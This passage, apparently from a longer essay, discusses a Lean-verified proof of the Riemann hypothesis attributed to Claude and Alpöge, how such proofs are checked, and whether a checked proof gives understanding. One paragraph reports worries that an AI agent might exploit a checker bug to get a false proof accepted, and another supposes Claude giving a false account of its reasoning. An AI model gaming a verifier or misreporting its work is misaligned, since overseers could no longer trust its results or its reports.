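A small program called the kernel does this checking. The rest of Lean, including the tools that help people and AI systems write proofs, can contain mistakes without causing Lean to accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks whatever those tools produce.

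A proof that passes Lean's check may still prove the wrong statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for "natural numbers" and forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement would then be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true only because no such n exists, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

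This problem is common enough to matter. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed that it did.

An author can also slip in an extra assumption. Lean lets people declare axioms, which it accepts without proof, so anyone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it immediately.

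### Who checked the proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on 21 November. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) wrote that statement long before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. Two separate programs compared the Mathlib statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's files and found that the two matched.

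Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. The checkers used an exported copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not run.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he reports that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. A checker called nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that these results rely on. Rubinstein also tested the 76,000-line version, which passed six checkers after five hours. Both versions also prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes of particular kinds, such as those ending in 7.

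Using so many checkers guards against bugs in any one kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one when it could not find a real proof. Breitner had seen no agent do this without being asked to, but he built a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche also accepted the Riemann proof.

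### Why Claude's reliability doesn't matter

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 attempted proofs and 999 contain mistakes. The kernel rejects those 999 and accepts the other, which is as sound as if the system had never made a mistake. A rain forecaster that is right 9 times in 10 has a far better record, but its forecast for tomorrow can still be wrong.

The system's account of itself is equally irrelevant. If Claude gave a completely false account of how it arrived at √X, the proof would be just as good. A Lean proof can't contain a step like Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented cosine, because each line has to follow from earlier lines.

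Accepting the proof still requires some trust in the track record of the checkers. Breitner writes that few serious bugs turned up in Lean over many years, which is the kind of evidence computational reliabilism requires. Such evidence is much easier to gather for a small program with one fixed job than for a language model, and independent programs can check each other.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

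The certificate justifies believing the hypothesis. In one sense the files also contain the complete reason it is true, since every line follows from what came before, but no human has read them through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's comment to The Register on 24 November: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

By understanding, Buzzard means the kind that would let a mathematician sketch the argument on a blackboard and identify the key step. The length of the code is a poor guide to how far away that understanding is. The proof shrank to less than a two-hundredth of its original size in five days, but the version meant for reading is about four times as long as the shortest one.

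Rubinstein has made the most progress on an account that people can read. His guide, written with the help of three AI systems, grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and relies on the Lean code to prove them. A reader can therefore follow the last part of the proof but has to trust the computer for the harder part. The certificate doesn't cover the guide itself, which is ordinary prose, so a mistake in Rubinstein's description could misinform readers even though the theorem would still be true.

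People clearly want such accounts. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne's talk on the proof packed a lecture theatre in Cambridge.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, addresses the proof. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute considers formal verification insufficient under its rules, which also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

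How Claude found the argument is a further question. In his note, Alpöge describes who contributed which idea, as he might describe working with a colleague. After reporting the choice of √X, he adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" That is a reason to think the choice was good, but it doesn't explain what in the network produced it, and neither would understanding every line of the proof.

A mathematician may not need to know the answer, but it matters more to anyone trying to predict what Claude can do next. The certificate can't show whether the ability behind the proof extends far beyond mathematics and code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the possibility that it doesn't, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

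### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's argument

Mathematicians had a similar dispute in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. That map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. A computer spent more than 1,000 hours showing that, if a map contains any of these arrangements, a four-colouring of some smaller map can be extended to the whole map. Since every smaller map can be coloured with four colours, this one could be too, so no map needs five.

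Nobody could check all the cases by hand, and some mathematicians were reluctant to accept the result. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. For Thurston, the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and proofs are only one means to it.

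Mathematicians could follow the strategy of the 1976 proof of the four color theorem, but they had to trust a program that Appel and Haken's team had written for it. With the Riemann proof in 2026, they had excellent evidence that every step was valid but only a rough idea of the strategy.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take Thurston's position further. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight, which Claude's does not. That fairly describes what mathematicians hope for, but it is a poor reason to withhold the word "proof" from an argument whose every step is valid. They concede that the proofs mathematicians write often have gaps and small mistakes. Terence Tao's proposal seems more useful. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao called for less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem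 and more on "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Thomas Hales, by contrast, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". In 1998 he announced a proof, partly by computer, of the best way to stack spheres, and after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Turning it into a formal proof then took about 20 years of human labour. The October release from OpenAI shows why reliability still matters, because a sign error has since led authors to withdraw three of the papers that came without Lean code.

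Correctness is also enough for a great deal of mathematics. Hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and all of those results became unconditional on 20 November. Schoenfeld's limit on the error in counting primes is now a theorem, and someone can use it without opening any of the 175,187 files.

Understanding the proof matters more for the next problem. Williams quotes Tao's remark from March that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between old kinds. They can't apply a new idea elsewhere until somebody has found it in the code. Lean may help them find it, since a reader can look up exactly what any step depends on. Buzzard (2022) had already argued in *What is the point of computers?* that the same tools would help people communicate and teach mathematics.

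Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof without AI. He says the 940-page manuscript is far from ready. People can read it, but nobody yet knows whether it is right.

### Why a diagnosis can't be checked this way

Lean can check the Riemann proof because someone could state the hypothesis exactly. That is difficult even in some parts of mathematics. Buzzard reports that just to state the Hodge conjecture formally, another Clay Institute problem, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

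"This patient has pneumonia" has no formal statement like that of the Riemann hypothesis. A hospital could invent one, such as "more than a certain share of the lung area on the X-ray is brighter than a certain value." A computer could then prove that an image met this definition, but no proof could show that the definition correctly identifies pneumonia, so a doctor would still have to judge that.

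People can sometimes verify the software. Someone could prove in Lean that the toy lender's rule never refuses an applicant with at most two late payments and an unlisted postcode, since such a person scores at most 4. The proof would cover every possible applicant, not just the ones the lender tests. *Type Checking in Lean 4* distinguishes trusting a proof, which requires trusting only the checker, from trusting a program after a computer has translated it into a form it can run. So the lender would still need some assurance that the program in use was the one in the proof.

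A hospital could likewise prove that an edited pneumonia model never lowers its estimate of a patient's risk because she has asthma, but not that she would survive at home. Her survival depends on her lungs and her care, and the only evidence about those comes from patients. The lender also could not prove that an applicant it refused would have failed to repay.
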